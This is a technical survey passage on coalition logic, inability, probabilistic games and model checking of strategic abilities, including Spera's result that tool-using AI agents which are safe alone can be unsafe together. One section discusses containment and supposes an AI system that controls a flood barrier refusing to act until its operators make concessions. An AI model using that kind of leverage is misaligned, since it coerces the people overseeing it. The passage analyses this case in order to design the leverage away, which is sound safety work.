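The strategies so far have been deterministic: they prescribe one definite action in each situation. A randomised strategy prescribes a probability for each available action. Suppose the intruder in TWO DOORS takes the left door with probability p, and the guard independently watches it with probability q. The intruder gets in if they choose different doors, so

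> probability of a breach = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

If p = 1/2, this equals 1/2 whatever q is. An intruder who tosses a fair coin therefore has an even chance, and the guard can't reduce it. By the same formula, a guard who tosses a fair coin keeps the chance at 1/2 whatever the intruder does.

The rules could instead let a caught intruder go back outside and try again. An intruder who tosses a coin every time fails each try with probability 1/2, so the first n tries all fail with probability 2^(−n), and the probability of a breach within n tries is 1 − 2^(−n). This is 1,023/1,024, or about 99.9%, for ten tries, and 1 for unlimited tries. The intruder needs two tries on average.

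Yet ¬⟨⟨intruder⟩⟩F *breach* is true in this version as well. For every deterministic strategy of the intruder, some strategy of the guard picks the right door every time. The formula stays true even if the intruder tosses a coin, because the guard could still guess right forever, although the probability of this is 0. The specification therefore holds under both sets of rules, even though the change raised the intruder's chance of success from one half to near certainty.

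de Alfaro and colleagues study this game with snowballs. One player throws at the left or the right window, and the other stands behind one of them. A hit ends the game, and a miss starts another round. They call it "rather counterintuitive" to conclude that the thrower cannot win, since the other player has no way of guessing the right window for ever. In their account, the trouble is that the definition requires the thrower to win against every strategy, however unlikely it is that the other player would choose that one. They distinguish three ways of winning. With C as the player who wants to reach a bad state, they are:

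- Sure: C has a strategy with which every possible play reaches a bad state, whatever the others do. This is the condition ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F *bad*.
- Almost-sure: C has a strategy with which the play reaches a bad state with probability 1, whatever the others do.
- Limit-sure: for every ε > 0, C has a strategy with which the probability of reaching a bad state is greater than 1 − ε, whatever the others do.

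Sure winning implies almost-sure winning, which implies limit-sure winning. The repeated TWO DOORS is almost-sure but not sure for the intruder.

Another of their games is limit-sure but not almost-sure. A runner hiding behind a hill wants to get home, and a thrower has one snowball. In each round the runner hides or runs, and the thrower waits or throws. If the runner runs while the thrower waits, the runner gets home. If the runner runs as the thrower throws, the snowball hits. If the runner hides while the thrower throws, the runner can then go home safely. If the runner hides and the thrower waits, they play another round.

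Suppose the runner runs with probability p in each round. The thrower's best strategy is to throw in the first round, which hits with probability p, so the runner gets home with probability at least 1 − p. With p = 0.01, that is at least 99%. The runner can bring the probability as close to 1 as they like by choosing a smaller p, but may then wait longer. If the thrower never throws, a runner with p = 0.01 waits 100 rounds on average.

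But the runner cannot reach probability 1. In the 1998 conference version of *Concurrent Reachability Games*, de Alfaro and colleagues give the thrower a strategy that always leaves the runner some chance of failing. Before the game, the thrower secretly tosses a coin. On heads, the thrower never throws. On tails, the thrower throws with probability 1/2 in each round until the snowball is gone. A runner who waits for the throw before running will wait forever if the coin came up heads, while one who may run earlier risks being hit if it came up tails.

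A security requirement that rules out only almost-sure winning is not enough, because it would accept a system in which a patient attacker can succeed with probability 99.99%. Ruling out limit-sure winning is better, because de Alfaro and colleagues prove that the other agents then have a strategy that keeps the attacker's chance of success below some fixed number less than 1. That number may still be very close to 1.

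These distinctions disappear in turn-based games without chance, as *A survey of stochastic omega regular games* also notes. If C cannot force a bad state in such a game, the others can avoid lost states forever, even if C randomises its moves. The highest probability of a bad state that C can guarantee in these games is therefore either 0 or 1.

### Putting a bound on the probability

A designer can instead set a bound θ and require that C be unable to make the harm likelier than θ. As with the deterministic requirements, there are two versions:

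- C cannot guarantee a probability above θ. For every strategy of C, the others have a reply that brings the probability down to θ, or as close to θ as they like.
- The others can hold the probability to θ. They have one strategy with which it is at most θ, whatever C does.

With deterministic strategies, these versions can differ as much as possible. In one try at TWO DOORS, the intruder cannot guarantee any probability above 0, because the guard may pick the same door, and the guard cannot hold the probability below 1, because the intruder may pick the other door. With randomised strategies, the versions agree, because the intruder can guarantee a probability of 1/2 and the guard can keep it from going higher.

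This is an instance of a general result. The value of a game is the highest probability that C can guarantee, or come arbitrarily close to guaranteeing:

Let v be the highest probability of reaching a bad state that coalition C can guarantee, or come arbitrarily close to guaranteeing, whatever strategies the other agents use.

Here "sup" and "inf" are the least upper bound and the greatest lower bound, which replace the maximum and minimum when no best strategy exists. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that the order of "sup" and "inf" does not matter in a finite one-step game between two sides with opposed aims. For games of many steps with finitely many states and actions, de Alfaro and colleagues cite a similar result, that both sides have strategies that come within ε of the value for every ε > 0. So if C cannot guarantee a probability above θ, then for every ε > 0 the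 others have a single strategy that keeps it at or below θ + ε. Apart from this margin, "C cannot force" and "the others can prevent" are equivalent when both are statements about probability.

The value can also differ between systems in which the deterministic formula has the same truth value. With k doors and one guard, an intruder who picks a door at random gets in with probability 1 − 1/k, and a guard who picks at random prevents any higher probability. The value of a single try is 0.5 with two doors and 0.999 with a thousand, although the intruder cannot force a breach in either building. A bound on the value can also help determine the rules. If the owner of the two-door building accepts a value of at most θ = 0.8, the rules may allow a caught intruder a second try, which raises the value to 0.75, but not a third, which would raise it to 0.875.

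At θ = 0, the requirement becomes preventability again. De Alfaro and colleagues found that sure, almost-sure and limit-sure winning coincide when the aim is to keep something from ever happening. So if the others can bring the probability of harm as close to 0 as they like, they also have a strategy that rules it out. If they cannot prevent the harm, C can therefore guarantee it some probability above 0. De Alfaro and colleagues give fast algorithms for sorting states into the three kinds of winning, but working out whether the value exceeds a given θ is harder.

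The value treats the agents outside C as one player, which matters if they can't coordinate. Suppose the building has two doors and two guards, and both guards must be at the intruder's door to catch the intruder. If the guards share one coin toss that the intruder can't see and go to the same door, the probability of a breach is 1/2. If each guard tosses a separate coin, it rises to 3/4, and no other way of choosing independently guarantees a lower probability.

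A bound on the value also assumes that the others play well. If the guard always watches the left door instead of tossing the coin, an intruder who notices gets in every time. An owner who relies on θ = 1/2 therefore has to make sure that the guard tosses the coin and that the intruder can't see how it lands.

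## How does inability depend on who joins and how the bad outcome is described?

A negative specification names a coalition and a bad outcome, and both can change after someone has checked it. Two employees who used to work separately may start to collude, or an engineer may add a new kind of accident to the list of bad outcomes. The axioms of Coalition Logic, Pauly's logic of what coalitions can enforce in one step, can be used to determine whether the earlier result still applies after such a change.

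### The axioms

Write ⊤ for a statement that is always true and ⊥ for one that is always false. Li and Ju (2024), in *A minimal coalition logic*, list Pauly's axioms. Besides the tautologies of ordinary propositional logic there are five, which hold for all coalitions C and D and all statements φ and ψ:

- Monotonicity, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X (φ ∧ ψ) → ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X φ: if C can enforce φ and ψ together, C can enforce φ.
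- Liveness, ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩X ⊥: no coalition can enforce a contradiction.
- Safety, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X ⊤: every coalition can enforce what is true anyway. (This is a third technical use of the word "safety".)
- Superadditivity, (⟨⟨C⟩⟩X φ ∧ ⟨⟨D⟩⟩X ψ) → ⟨⟨C ∪ D⟩⟩X (φ ∧ ψ), if C and D have no members in common: two separate coalitions can combine what they can enforce.
- Maximality, ¬⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X ¬φ → ⟨⟨N⟩⟩X φ: if φ is not ruled out, all the agents together can enforce it.

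The logic also has two rules of inference. The first allows us to infer ψ from φ and "if φ then ψ". The second allows us to infer that ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X φ and ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X ψ are provably equivalent if φ and ψ are.

Superadditivity requires that the coalitions have no members in common. In RELEASE, where a file goes out if at least two of three officers approve, officers 1 and 2 can force the file's release or block it. They can't do both, because they would have to approve and refuse at the same time.

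Pauly proved that a formula follows from these axioms exactly when it is true at every state of every model. Goranko and colleagues later found a mistake in a related theorem. Pauly had claimed that any assignment of powers to coalitions comes from some game if it meets conditions that match the axioms. Their counterexample has one agent, who can enforce every infinite set of whole numbers but no finite set. No game gives a lone agent this power, because each of its actions leads to a single number, so it can enforce the set containing just that number. The completeness result still holds, because a formula that fails in some model also fails in a finite one, and Pauly's claim is correct for finite models.

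### Adding members and broadening the outcome

Suppose C is part of a larger coalition D, and C can enforce φ. The other members of D can enforce ⊤, so by superadditivity D can enforce φ ∧ ⊤, which is equivalent to φ. In practice, the extra members can do whatever they like while C carries out its plan. Read backwards, this gives the most useful law for a specifier:

> If a coalition cannot enforce an outcome, no part of that coalition can enforce it.

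For example, if RELEASE let the file go out only when all three officers approve, officers 1 and 2 could not force the release together, because officer 3 might refuse. It follows that neither could force it alone.

The law does not work in the other direction. In the original RELEASE, neither officer 1 nor officer 2 can force the release alone, but together they can. Superadditivity therefore has no counterpart for inability, as Wang points out in *A Logic of Inability*, and finding that no single officer can force the release does not show that no pair can.

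A similar law applies to the outcome. If φ entails ψ, then φ is equivalent to ψ ∧ φ, so by monotonicity any coalition that can enforce φ can enforce ψ. Hence:

> If a coalition cannot enforce an outcome, it cannot enforce any outcome that entails it.

Suppose the states of RELEASE also record the number of approvals. Officer 1 cannot force the release, so officer 1 cannot force a unanimous release either. Officers 1 and 2 cannot force a unanimous release, but it does not follow that they cannot force a release. A designer who wrote "no pair can force a unanimous release" would approve a procedure in which any pair can release the file. Describing the bad outcome too broadly is therefore safer than describing it too narrowly, although a very broad description may rule out things the system is supposed to do.

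Both laws also hold for plays of many steps, because the extra members can follow any strategies, and a play that reaches a state where φ is true also reaches one where ψ is true.

Both laws also hold in Li and Ju's minimal logic. This logic drops three assumptions behind Pauly's axioms that Li and Ju object to: that every coalition always has an available action, that agents' actions never interfere with each other, and that the actions of all the agents together determine a single outcome.

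Superadditivity fails in one of Li and Ju's examples, where two people are in a room with one chair and either can sit, but not both. Li and Ju count sitting as available to each person, though only if the other stands. Each can then "ensure" that they are the one sitting, although they cannot both sit. The previous section's proof that a preventable outcome is also non-enforceable fails in such a model, because it assumes that C and the outsiders can carry out their strategies together. A modeller can avoid the problem by treating the actions as attempts to sit, but then has to specify who gets the chair if both try.

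### Several bad states at once

A hospital has two wards and an emergency generator that can supply only one of them. A saboteur can cut the mains or leave them alone. At the same moment, an engineer selects the ward that the generator will supply if the mains fail. There are two bad outcomes:

> t1: ward 1 is dark. t2: ward 2 is dark.

The saboteur cannot force t1, because the engineer may select ward 1. Nor can the saboteur force t2, because the engineer may select ward 2. Yet cutting the mains is certain to leave one of the wards dark. In symbols, these three formulas are all true:

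> ¬⟨⟨saboteur⟩⟩X t1
>
> ¬⟨⟨saboteur⟩⟩X t2
>
> ⟨⟨saboteur⟩⟩X (t1 ∨ t2)

Wang uses "coarse-grained control" for the ability to guarantee that one of several outcomes occurs without being able to choose which. A saboteur with this kind of control over a hospital's two wards can always put one of them in the dark. A safety inspector who checked the wards separately would still pass both, because the saboteur cannot force a particular ward to go dark.

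The remedy is to check the single statement *bad* = t1 ∨ t2, which joins all the bad states. Since t1 and t2 each entail *bad*, a saboteur who cannot force *bad* cannot force t1 or t2 either, so separate checks are unnecessary. With ten bad states, one check of the full set covers all 1,023 ways of choosing one or more of them. The inspector has to repeat the check whenever someone adds a state to the list, because a coalition that cannot force t1 ∨ t2 may be able to force t1 ∨ t2 ∨ t3.

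The grand coalition is an exception. Li and Ju give an alternative version of Pauly's axioms that includes this one:

> ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X (φ ∨ ψ) → (⟨⟨C⟩⟩X φ ∨ ⟨⟨N⟩⟩X ψ)

To see why the axiom holds, suppose C has a joint action that guarantees φ ∨ ψ but not φ. Some reply by the other agents then makes φ false, so ψ must be true, and all the agents together can enforce ψ by choosing that action and that reply. In the hospital, the saboteur and the engineer can together darken ward 2. If C is the grand coalition N, the axiom means that N can enforce φ ∨ ψ only if it can enforce φ or can enforce ψ. If the requirement is that no coalition at all can bring about a bad state, one can therefore check each bad state separately.

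Joining outcomes with "or" makes sense only if they are bad for the same purpose. A fair coin toss requires that Alice can force neither a match nor a mismatch. She can force "match or mismatch" because it is always true, but this is not a defect in the game.

An agent may be able to force either of two outcomes without being able to force both together. Suppose a technician has time to erase either the main copy of an archive or the backup, but not both. If one copy is enough to restore the archive, the right bad outcome to specify is "both copies are lost". The technician cannot force that outcome, so the system meets the requirement, even though it would fail a separate check for each copy.

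### Limits on collusion

Security requirements often put a limit on how many people may have to collude before they can do harm. Suppose a company has ten agents and requires that no coalition of up to three can force a bad outcome. The number of such coalitions, including the empty one, is

> 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176.

The company needs to check only the 120 coalitions with exactly three members. Each of the 56 smaller coalitions is part of one of these, so if no three-member coalition can force the outcome, no smaller one can either. The saving grows with the limit. If the limit is five, 252 checks cover 638 coalitions. If the agents are interchangeable, as the officers in RELEASE are, checking one coalition of the largest permitted size is enough.

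Failures carry over in the opposite direction, from smaller coalitions to the larger ones that contain them. If one pair can force the outcome, so can each of the eight triples that contain it, so the company need not check those triples.

When a system fails, it helps to know which groups are responsible. A minimal enforcing coalition is a group that can force the outcome, but no smaller part of it can. For example, suppose a bank sends a payment if the director approves it or if two clerks both approve it. The minimal enforcing coalitions are {director} and {clerk 1, clerk 2}. The director and clerk 1 can also force the payment together, but this pair is not minimal because the director can force it alone.

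No minimal enforcing coalition contains another, because a coalition is not minimal if a smaller coalition within it can force the outcome. Mathematicians call such a family of sets an antichain.

A coalition can force the outcome exactly when it contains a minimal enforcing coalition, so the list of minimal enforcing coalitions determines which groups can force it. No coalition on the list contains another, so by a theorem that Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928, the list for ten agents can have up to 252 members. If some agent belongs to every coalition on the list, nobody can force the outcome without that agent.

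### Pooling capabilities

The same structure appears in a simpler model of AI agents that use tools. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, describes each agent by a set of capabilities and uses rules that add new capabilities once all the prerequisites are present. The closure of a set of capabilities is the result of applying the rules to it until they add nothing new. A set is unsafe if its closure contains a forbidden capability.

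Suppose there are two rules:

- Anyone who has the password can read customer records.
- Anyone who can read customer records and can send messages outside the company can leak the records.

Suppose leaking the records is forbidden. An agent with only the password cannot leak them, because the closure of its abilities adds only the ability to read the records. An agent who can only send messages outside cannot leak them either. If the two agents pool their abilities, the password lets them read the records, and reading combined with sending lets them leak the records, so the closure contains the leak.

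Spera proves that two safe sets of capabilities can be unsafe together, using an even smaller example with three capabilities (one of them forbidden) and one rule. This cannot happen if every rule has only one prerequisite, because each capability in the closure then traces back to a single starting capability, and any agent who held that one could have obtained the others in the chain alone.

An unsafe set is minimal if removing any one capability makes it safe. Here the minimal unsafe sets, apart from the leak itself, are {password, send} and {read, send}. By Spera's criterion, a group whose members are each safe alone is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities contain a minimal unsafe set. As with minimal enforcing coalitions, none of these sets contains another. Once they are known, checking a new group only requires comparing its pooled capabilities with the list.

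Spera presents this as the first formal proof of its kind for AI agents, but acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. RELEASE illustrates the same general point with three officers. Spera adds some evidence about how common the rules are. In two public benchmarks, 42.6% of the records of AI agents using several tools contained a step with more than one prerequisite. This suggests that checking agents one at a time would miss many of the things they can do together, though it doesn't measure how often the combinations are dangerous.

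Unlike in models of strategic ability, nobody outside the group makes choices in this model. A rule applies whenever its prerequisites are present, and a capability, once obtained, is never lost. "Unsafe" therefore means that the group can reach the forbidden capability if nobody interferes. If an administrator might change the password before the agents use it, the group cannot force a leak, but it is still unsafe by Spera's criterion. Harrison and colleagues' test for leaked access rights likewise leaves out what trusted subjects might do to stop the leak.

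The hospital's problem does not arise in Spera's model either, because no engineer decides which of two forbidden capabilities the group obtains. One can therefore check each forbidden capability separately. But in both models, one has to check the agents in a group together.

### A separate operator for inability

In *A Logic of Inability*, Wang adds an operator to Coalition Logic for "C is unable to ensure φ", which is true exactly when ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩X φ is true. The completeness proof translates each formula of the enlarged logic into ordinary Coalition Logic by replacing "C is unable to ensure φ" with "it is not the case that C can ensure φ" throughout. If a formula is true in every model, so is its translation, which is therefore provable by Pauly's theorem. The enlarged logic also proves that every formula is equivalent to its translation, so the original formula is provable too.

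It follows that the extension is conservative: any formula without the new operator that one can prove in the enlarged logic was already provable in Coalition Logic. (Wang's printed list of axioms leaves out monotonicity, which does not follow from the others. The results hold once one puts it back.)

Wang accepts that the operator adds no expressive power, since anyone can write ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩X φ instead, but argues that a concept can deserve its own symbol even if it can be defined from others. Logicians, for example, keep a symbol for "possibly", though it means the same as "not necessarily not". Wang also compares inability with ignorance, which logicians first treated simply as the absence of knowledge and later found to have a rich theory.

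This is a good reason to study inability, but a weaker reason to have a separate operator for it. All the laws above are just as easy to state and prove with ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩X, and most of the valid ones are contrapositives of familiar laws of ability. For someone writing specifications, the most useful part of Wang's work is probably the catalogue of invalid laws, each with a small counterexample. It includes the false inferences about pairs of officers and about separate bad states, which are easy to make by accident.

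### Four kinds of power

The comparison with ignorance is not exact, as Wang notes. A person who is ignorant of whether it is raining knows neither that it is raining nor that it isn't, whereas ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩X φ denies only one of two abilities. Wang's later paper, *Beyond Ability*, considers both, which gives four cases:

- Full control: C can enforce φ and can enforce ¬φ.
- Positive determination: C can enforce φ but not ¬φ.
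- Adverse determination: C can enforce ¬φ but not φ.
- Full inability: C can enforce neither.

A coalition is always in exactly one of these cases. In one of Wang's examples, any of several monitors can trigger an emergency shutdown. Each has positive determination over the shutdown, because it can trigger the shutdown but can't stop another monitor from doing so. On a board that must agree unanimously, each member has adverse determination over a motion, because one vote is enough to block it but not to pass it.

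Wang also proposes a measure of how well a system resists collusion, called the robustness degree, which is the size of the smallest coalition that is not fully unable. The table shows the robustness degree for three versions of RELEASE that differ only in how many approvals the file needs. In each version, φ is "the file is released".

| Approvals needed | One officer | Two officers | Three officers | Smallest coalition that can force release | Robustness degree |
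|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive determination | positive determination | full control | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | full inability | full control | full control | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | adverse determination | adverse determination | full control | 3 | 1 |

If the release is the bad outcome, the version that needs three approvals is the hardest to abuse, since all three officers must collude. Yet its robustness degree is only 1, because any officer can block the release and so is not fully unable. The robustness degree measures how many agents it takes to either force or prevent the outcome, so a designer who wants a limit on collusion should instead count the members of the smallest coalition that can force the bad outcome.

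The grand coalition is never fully unable. Once every agent has chosen an action, the actions together lead to a single state where φ is either true or false, so the grand coalition can enforce at least one of φ and ¬φ. Wang's definition makes the robustness degree infinite if every coalition is fully unable, but this never happens, so the degree is at most the number of agents.

At the other extreme, if a breach is impossible, even the empty coalition can enforce ¬*breach*, and so can every larger coalition. No coalition is fully unable, so the robustness degree is 0. The safest possible system therefore gets the lowest possible score, the same as a system in which a breach is certain.

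The argument about the grand coalition depends on the assumption that the agents' actions fix a single outcome. Li and Ju describe a game in which two players throw dice and the higher number wins. If the players are the only agents in the model, they cannot force a win for either of them even by acting together, so every coalition is fully unable and the degree is infinite. *Completeness of coalition logics with seriality, independence of agents, or determinism* (2024) notes that counting nature as a player restores the assumption. But if nature chooses the numbers, it alone can decide who wins, so the degree drops from infinity to 1 even though the game is the same and neither player has gained any power.

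Full inability has a property, which Wang calls strategic contiguity, that lets two checks cover a whole range of outcomes. Suppose a clerk is fully unable with respect to both "the bank loses money" and "the bank loses more than $1 million". Then the clerk is fully unable with respect to every threshold in between, such as a loss of more than $500,000. The clerk cannot force this loss, because that would force the bank to lose money. Nor can the clerk guarantee that the loss stays at or below $500,000, because that would guarantee that it stays at or below $1 million.

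### Should a contained AI system be fully unable?

Wang suggests requiring full inability of AI systems that people want to contain. The usual negative specification requires only that the system cannot force a breach. Wang considers this insufficient because the system might still be able to guarantee that no breach occurs, and could use that ability as leverage.

Suppose an AI system controls a flood barrier that nobody else can raise. If a storm comes while the barrier is down, the town floods. The system meets the ordinary specification because it cannot force a flood, since there may be no storm. But it can prevent one by raising the barrier, so it could still demand something from the town in return for doing so.

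However, full inability means that the system cannot guarantee that there is no flood. Whatever the system does, the other agents, including the weather, can still produce one. The requirement therefore rules out designs in which floods are impossible and systems that reliably protect the town.

The requirement has a greater drawback if it also applies to people. A safety officer should be able to guarantee that no breach occurs, for example by locking a gate. An officer with that power is not fully unable, so a rule that every individual agent must be fully unable would prohibit this role. Wang's proposal avoids this problem as long as it applies only to the system under containment. Wang also warns that full inability does not ensure a good outcome and recommends combining it with powers for trusted supervisors.

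But full inability is neither necessary nor sufficient to remove the leverage. Suppose the town installs a hand crank, so that an operator can also raise the barrier. The system can still guarantee that there is no flood, so it is not fully unable, but it has no leverage because the operator doesn't need it. Now suppose the barrier rises only if the system and the operator both turn a key. The system alone can neither cause a flood nor prevent one, so it is fully unable. It still has leverage, because it can refuse to turn its key until the operator makes a concession.

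This second case illustrates Wang's point that an agent that is fully unable alone may still be decisive in a larger coalition. The system has leverage because it is indispensable, meaning that it belongs to every minimal coalition that can keep the town dry. To remove that leverage, the designer should require that a trusted group excluding the system be able to prevent a flood. The hand crank meets this requirement. The requirement also guarantees that the system cannot force a flood, since the trusted group could prevent it.

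Full inability is more suitable when neither outcome is bad in itself. For example, in an election between two candidates, no single official should be able to guarantee either candidate's victory or defeat.

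## How can a computer check that a coalition cannot force a bad state?

The laws of coalitional power allow a result about one coalition to be inferred from a result about another, but they require a first result to start from. A small table is enough to find it for three officers and one vote. For larger systems, engineers use model checking, in which an algorithm takes a model of the system and a formula and finds the states where the formula is true.

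### Working backwards from the bad states

Alur and colleagues build their algorithm for ATL on one operation, Pre. For a set of states Z, Pre(C, Z) is the set of states from which coalition C can force the next state to be in Z.

To check ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩F *bad*, the computer does the following:

1. Let Z be the set of bad states.
2. Add every state in Pre(C, Z) to Z.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

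The final Z contains exactly the states from which C can force a bad state, so the requirement holds at every state outside Z. If the model has finitely many states, the loop stops, because every round except the last adds at least one state to Z.

In TWO DOORS, where an intruder picks a door while a guard picks one to watch, C is the intruder alone and the loop runs as follows:

- At the start, Z = {*breach*}.
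- In round 1, *inside* joins, because the intruder can open the vault from there whatever the guard does. No action leads from *outside* or *caught* to *breach* in one step, so Z = {*breach*, *inside*}.
- In round 2, nothing joins. From *outside*, either door leads to *caught* if the guard is watching it, and *caught* only leads back to itself.

The requirement therefore holds at *outside*, where the play begins. If C consisted of both the intruder and the guard, the computation would have added *outside* to the set in round 2, because the two can agree to pick different doors.

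Checking preventability takes a loop that removes states instead of adding them. To find the states from which the guard can keep the breach from ever happening, the computer starts with every state except *breach* and repeatedly removes those from which the guard cannot force the next state to stay in the set. The first round removes *inside*. The second removes *outside*, because neither door is certain to keep the intruder out. Only *caught* remains, so *outside* passes the first check but fails this one.

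The algorithm evaluates longer formulas from the inside out. One requirement for the railroad crossing was that, whenever the train is outside the gate, the controller cannot force it in. The computer first looks for states from which the controller can force the train in, starting with Z = {*in gate*}. It adds no states to Z, because from any state outside the gate, the controller has no action that is certain to put the train in the gate at the next step. The controller therefore cannot force the train in from any state outside the gate, so the requirement holds at every state in the model and at every point of every play.

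### The evidence for each answer

When a state joins Z, the computer can record the coalition's joint action that put it there. If the starting state ends up in Z, the recorded actions form an attacking strategy. The action recorded for a state that joined in round k leads to a state that joined earlier, whatever the agents outside the coalition do, so the play reaches a bad state within k steps. The strategy depends only on the current state, and an engineer can read it as a description of the flaw.

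If the starting state stays outside Z, there is evidence for that answer too. Call a set S of states a certificate if it meets three conditions:

- S contains the starting state.
- S contains no bad state.
- For every state s in S and every joint action a that C has at s, the others have a joint action b such that the next state, o(s, a, b), is in S.

For TWO DOORS, {*outside*, *caught*} is a certificate. The table covers every case of the last condition.

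| State | Intruder's action | Guard's reply | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| *outside* | left door | watch the left door | *caught* |
| *outside* | right door | watch the right door | *caught* |
| *caught* | wait | wait | *caught* |

A certificate proves that C cannot force a bad state. Suppose C follows an arbitrary strategy σ. The play starts in S, and whatever joint action σ prescribes there, the others have a reply that keeps the next state in S. The same holds at every later step, even though σ's choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. These replies produce an infinite play that agrees with σ and never leaves S, so it never reaches a bad state, and σ therefore does not force one.

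When the requirement holds in a finite model, the states outside the loop's final Z form a certificate. If C had a joint action at one of these states that led into Z whatever the other agents did, the loop would have added that state to Z.

A much simpler program can therefore test the model checker's answer by going through S once and looking for a reply to each joint action.

### How the work grows

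Alur and colleagues prove that checking a formula of length ℓ takes time at most proportional to m × ℓ, where m is the number of transitions. A transition is one state together with one combination of everybody's actions. Their method solves the game between protagonist and antagonist described earlier, and processes each transition a fixed number of times. They also show that the problem is PTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time.

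But m grows very fast with the number of agents, which makes this less practical than it sounds. If each agent has two actions, every state has 1,024 combinations of actions for 10 agents and 1,048,576 for 20. The number of states tends to grow in the same way. If each of the 20 agents also has a switch that is on or off, the model has 1,048,576 states and more than a trillion transitions.

Many of these combinations may lead to the same result. If 20 officers vote on a release, there are over a million combinations of votes but only two outcomes, so there are at most three sets of outcomes that a given coalition can force: *released* alone, *withheld* alone, or either. In *Efficient Model Checking for the Alternating-Time μ-Calculus via Effectivity Frames*, Hausmann, Humml and colleagues (2025) tested whether it helps to compute such sets once, before checking begins, and then look them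 up.

Whether the sets saved time depended on the game. In one game, each agent picks a number and the next state is the running total modulo 10, so many combinations lead to the same state. With the sets, the checking time stayed roughly constant as the agents got more numbers to choose from, while it kept rising without them. In another game, knights attack each other's castles or defend their own, and almost every combination leads to a different state. Computing the sets took more time there than they saved. The time needed to compute them also grows quickly, because the computer still has to go through every combination once.

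Engineers rarely write out every transition of a large model. They write a short program for each agent, and the computer combines these into the model. The model can be exponentially larger than the programs, so an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the model can take time exponential in the length of the programs. Deciding whether one side can force a given outcome in games described this way is EXPTIME-complete, which implies that no algorithm solves all of them in time polynomial in the length of the programs.

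### Formulas in place of lists

Even so, many large models are regular enough for a computer to handle without listing their states. A system with 40 switches has about 1.1 trillion states, but the short formula "switch 1 is on" describes half of them. Symbolic model checking represents Z by such a formula and computes Pre by operating on the formula. To do this, the computer simplifies "there is a joint action a of C such that, for every joint action b of the others, Z holds at o(s, a, b)" until only the variables that describe s are left.

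The usual data structure is the binary decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no questions about the variables in which identical parts appear only once. How much it saves depends on the system. In the castle game, the symbolic checker MCMAS was consistently faster than the tool of Hausmann and colleagues, which goes through states one at a time. With the running totals, their tool became faster than MCMAS as the number of choices and agents grew, at least when the time to compute the sets was not counted.

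*ATL∗AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) compares the two approaches within one tool by checking whether a coalition can force a counter to reach its maximum within a limited number of steps. Going through the states individually took over 27 hours for a model with nearly 500,000 states, while the symbolic version took under an hour and a half for a model with more than three million.

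They also modelled an attack on a company network with five servers, one attacker and two defenders who share a budget. The symbolic checker took less than an hour to decide what the attacker could force, even with more than a million states. For the defenders, they checked a requirement of the preventable kind, namely that the defenders have a strategy which leaves no server compromised at the end of ten steps. The smallest budget that met this requirement was 10, 12 or 14 units, depending on the rule for when a defender was suspicious enough to act. These rules stand in for the defenders' limited view of the attack. A minimum budget is more useful than a plain yes or no, but it is only as accurate as the costs that the modellers gave to each action.

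### Systems with infinitely many states

A model has infinitely many states if it includes a counter, queue or account balance with no upper limit. A formula such as "y is at most 5" can still describe a set of these states. A model checker handles such formulas using an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a formula about numbers or other data has a solution.

The loop may never stop. Suppose C can lower a whole number y by 1 at each step, and a state is bad if y is 0 or less. Round 1 adds the state with y = 1, round 2 adds y = 2, and so on. C can force a bad state from every starting value, but no round completes the set.

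A person would see at once that y keeps falling and must reach 0. Acceleration builds this kind of argument into the loop. Once the computer has proved that C can keep some quantity falling until it reaches the target, it adds all the states concerned in a single step. Heim and Dimitrova (2026), in *Modular Attractor Acceleration in Infinite-State Games (Full Version)*, build harder arguments of this kind from easier ones. In one of their games, a player must lower y to 0, but can lower it only when another number, x, is 0 or less or when the opponent allows it. Each time y falls, the opponent can set x to any value. The player still wins, because at each step either y falls, or y stays the same and x falls. Since x can fall only finitely many times before y does, and y never rises, y eventually reaches 0.

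In these games one side chooses and the other then replies, so C can take the first part and everyone else together the second.

Heim and Dimitrova added their method to Issy, a tool for infinite-state systems introduced in *Issy* (2025), and ran it on 239 problems from the literature with a limit of 20 minutes each. The new method solved 195 problems, Issy's standard version solved 191, and a version without acceleration solved 113. Acceleration therefore makes a large difference, while the new method mainly adds problems of a kind that could not be solved before, including 13 that no other tool in the comparison solved. No tool can solve every such game, because the general problem is undecidable. If the time runs out, the engineer has no evidence about whether the coalition can force the bad state.

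A certificate can settle the matter without the loop, because the proof that a certificate suffices never assumed that S was finite. Suppose that at each step a client withdraws any amount from an account, while the bank deposits any amount, and a negative balance is bad. Then "the balance is at least 0" describes a certificate, because the bank can always match the withdrawal. The solver only has to confirm one formula:

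> For every balance x ≥ 0 and withdrawal w ≥ 0, there is a deposit d ≥ 0 such that x − w + d ≥ 0.

The hard part is finding a suitable set. Belardinelli and Malvone, in *Verifying Strategic Abilities in Multi-Agent Systems via First-Order Entailment*, take another approach, translating models and formulas into first-order logic so that general-purpose theorem provers can check them. Their method covers ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F *bad* but not its negation, so it can confirm that an attack exists but is not designed to prove that none does. This is because proving inability amounts to showing that there is a suitable set of states, and first-order logic can express "there is a state" but not "there is a set of states".

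### What the tools can check

MOCHA, which Alur and colleagues describe, was apparently the first model checker for ATL, but Hausmann and colleagues report that it no longer seems to be available. Most later comparisons use MCMAS, which also checks statements about what agents know. CGAAL, from Sørensen, Weirsøe and colleagues (2023), works on the fly. It explores the model as it goes and can stop once it has the answer.

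| Tool | What it can check | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| MOCHA | ATL | seems to be no longer available |
| MCMAS | ATL and agents' knowledge | finitely many states |
| CGAAL | ATL, exploring the model on the fly | finitely many states |
| COOL | the alternating-time μ-calculus, which includes ATL and ATL* | goes through states individually |
| ATL*AS | ATL* | slow or unable to finish on long formulas |
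| Issy | games with infinitely many states | two sides that move in turn; may not finish |
| PRISM-games | bounds on probabilities | numerical approximation |

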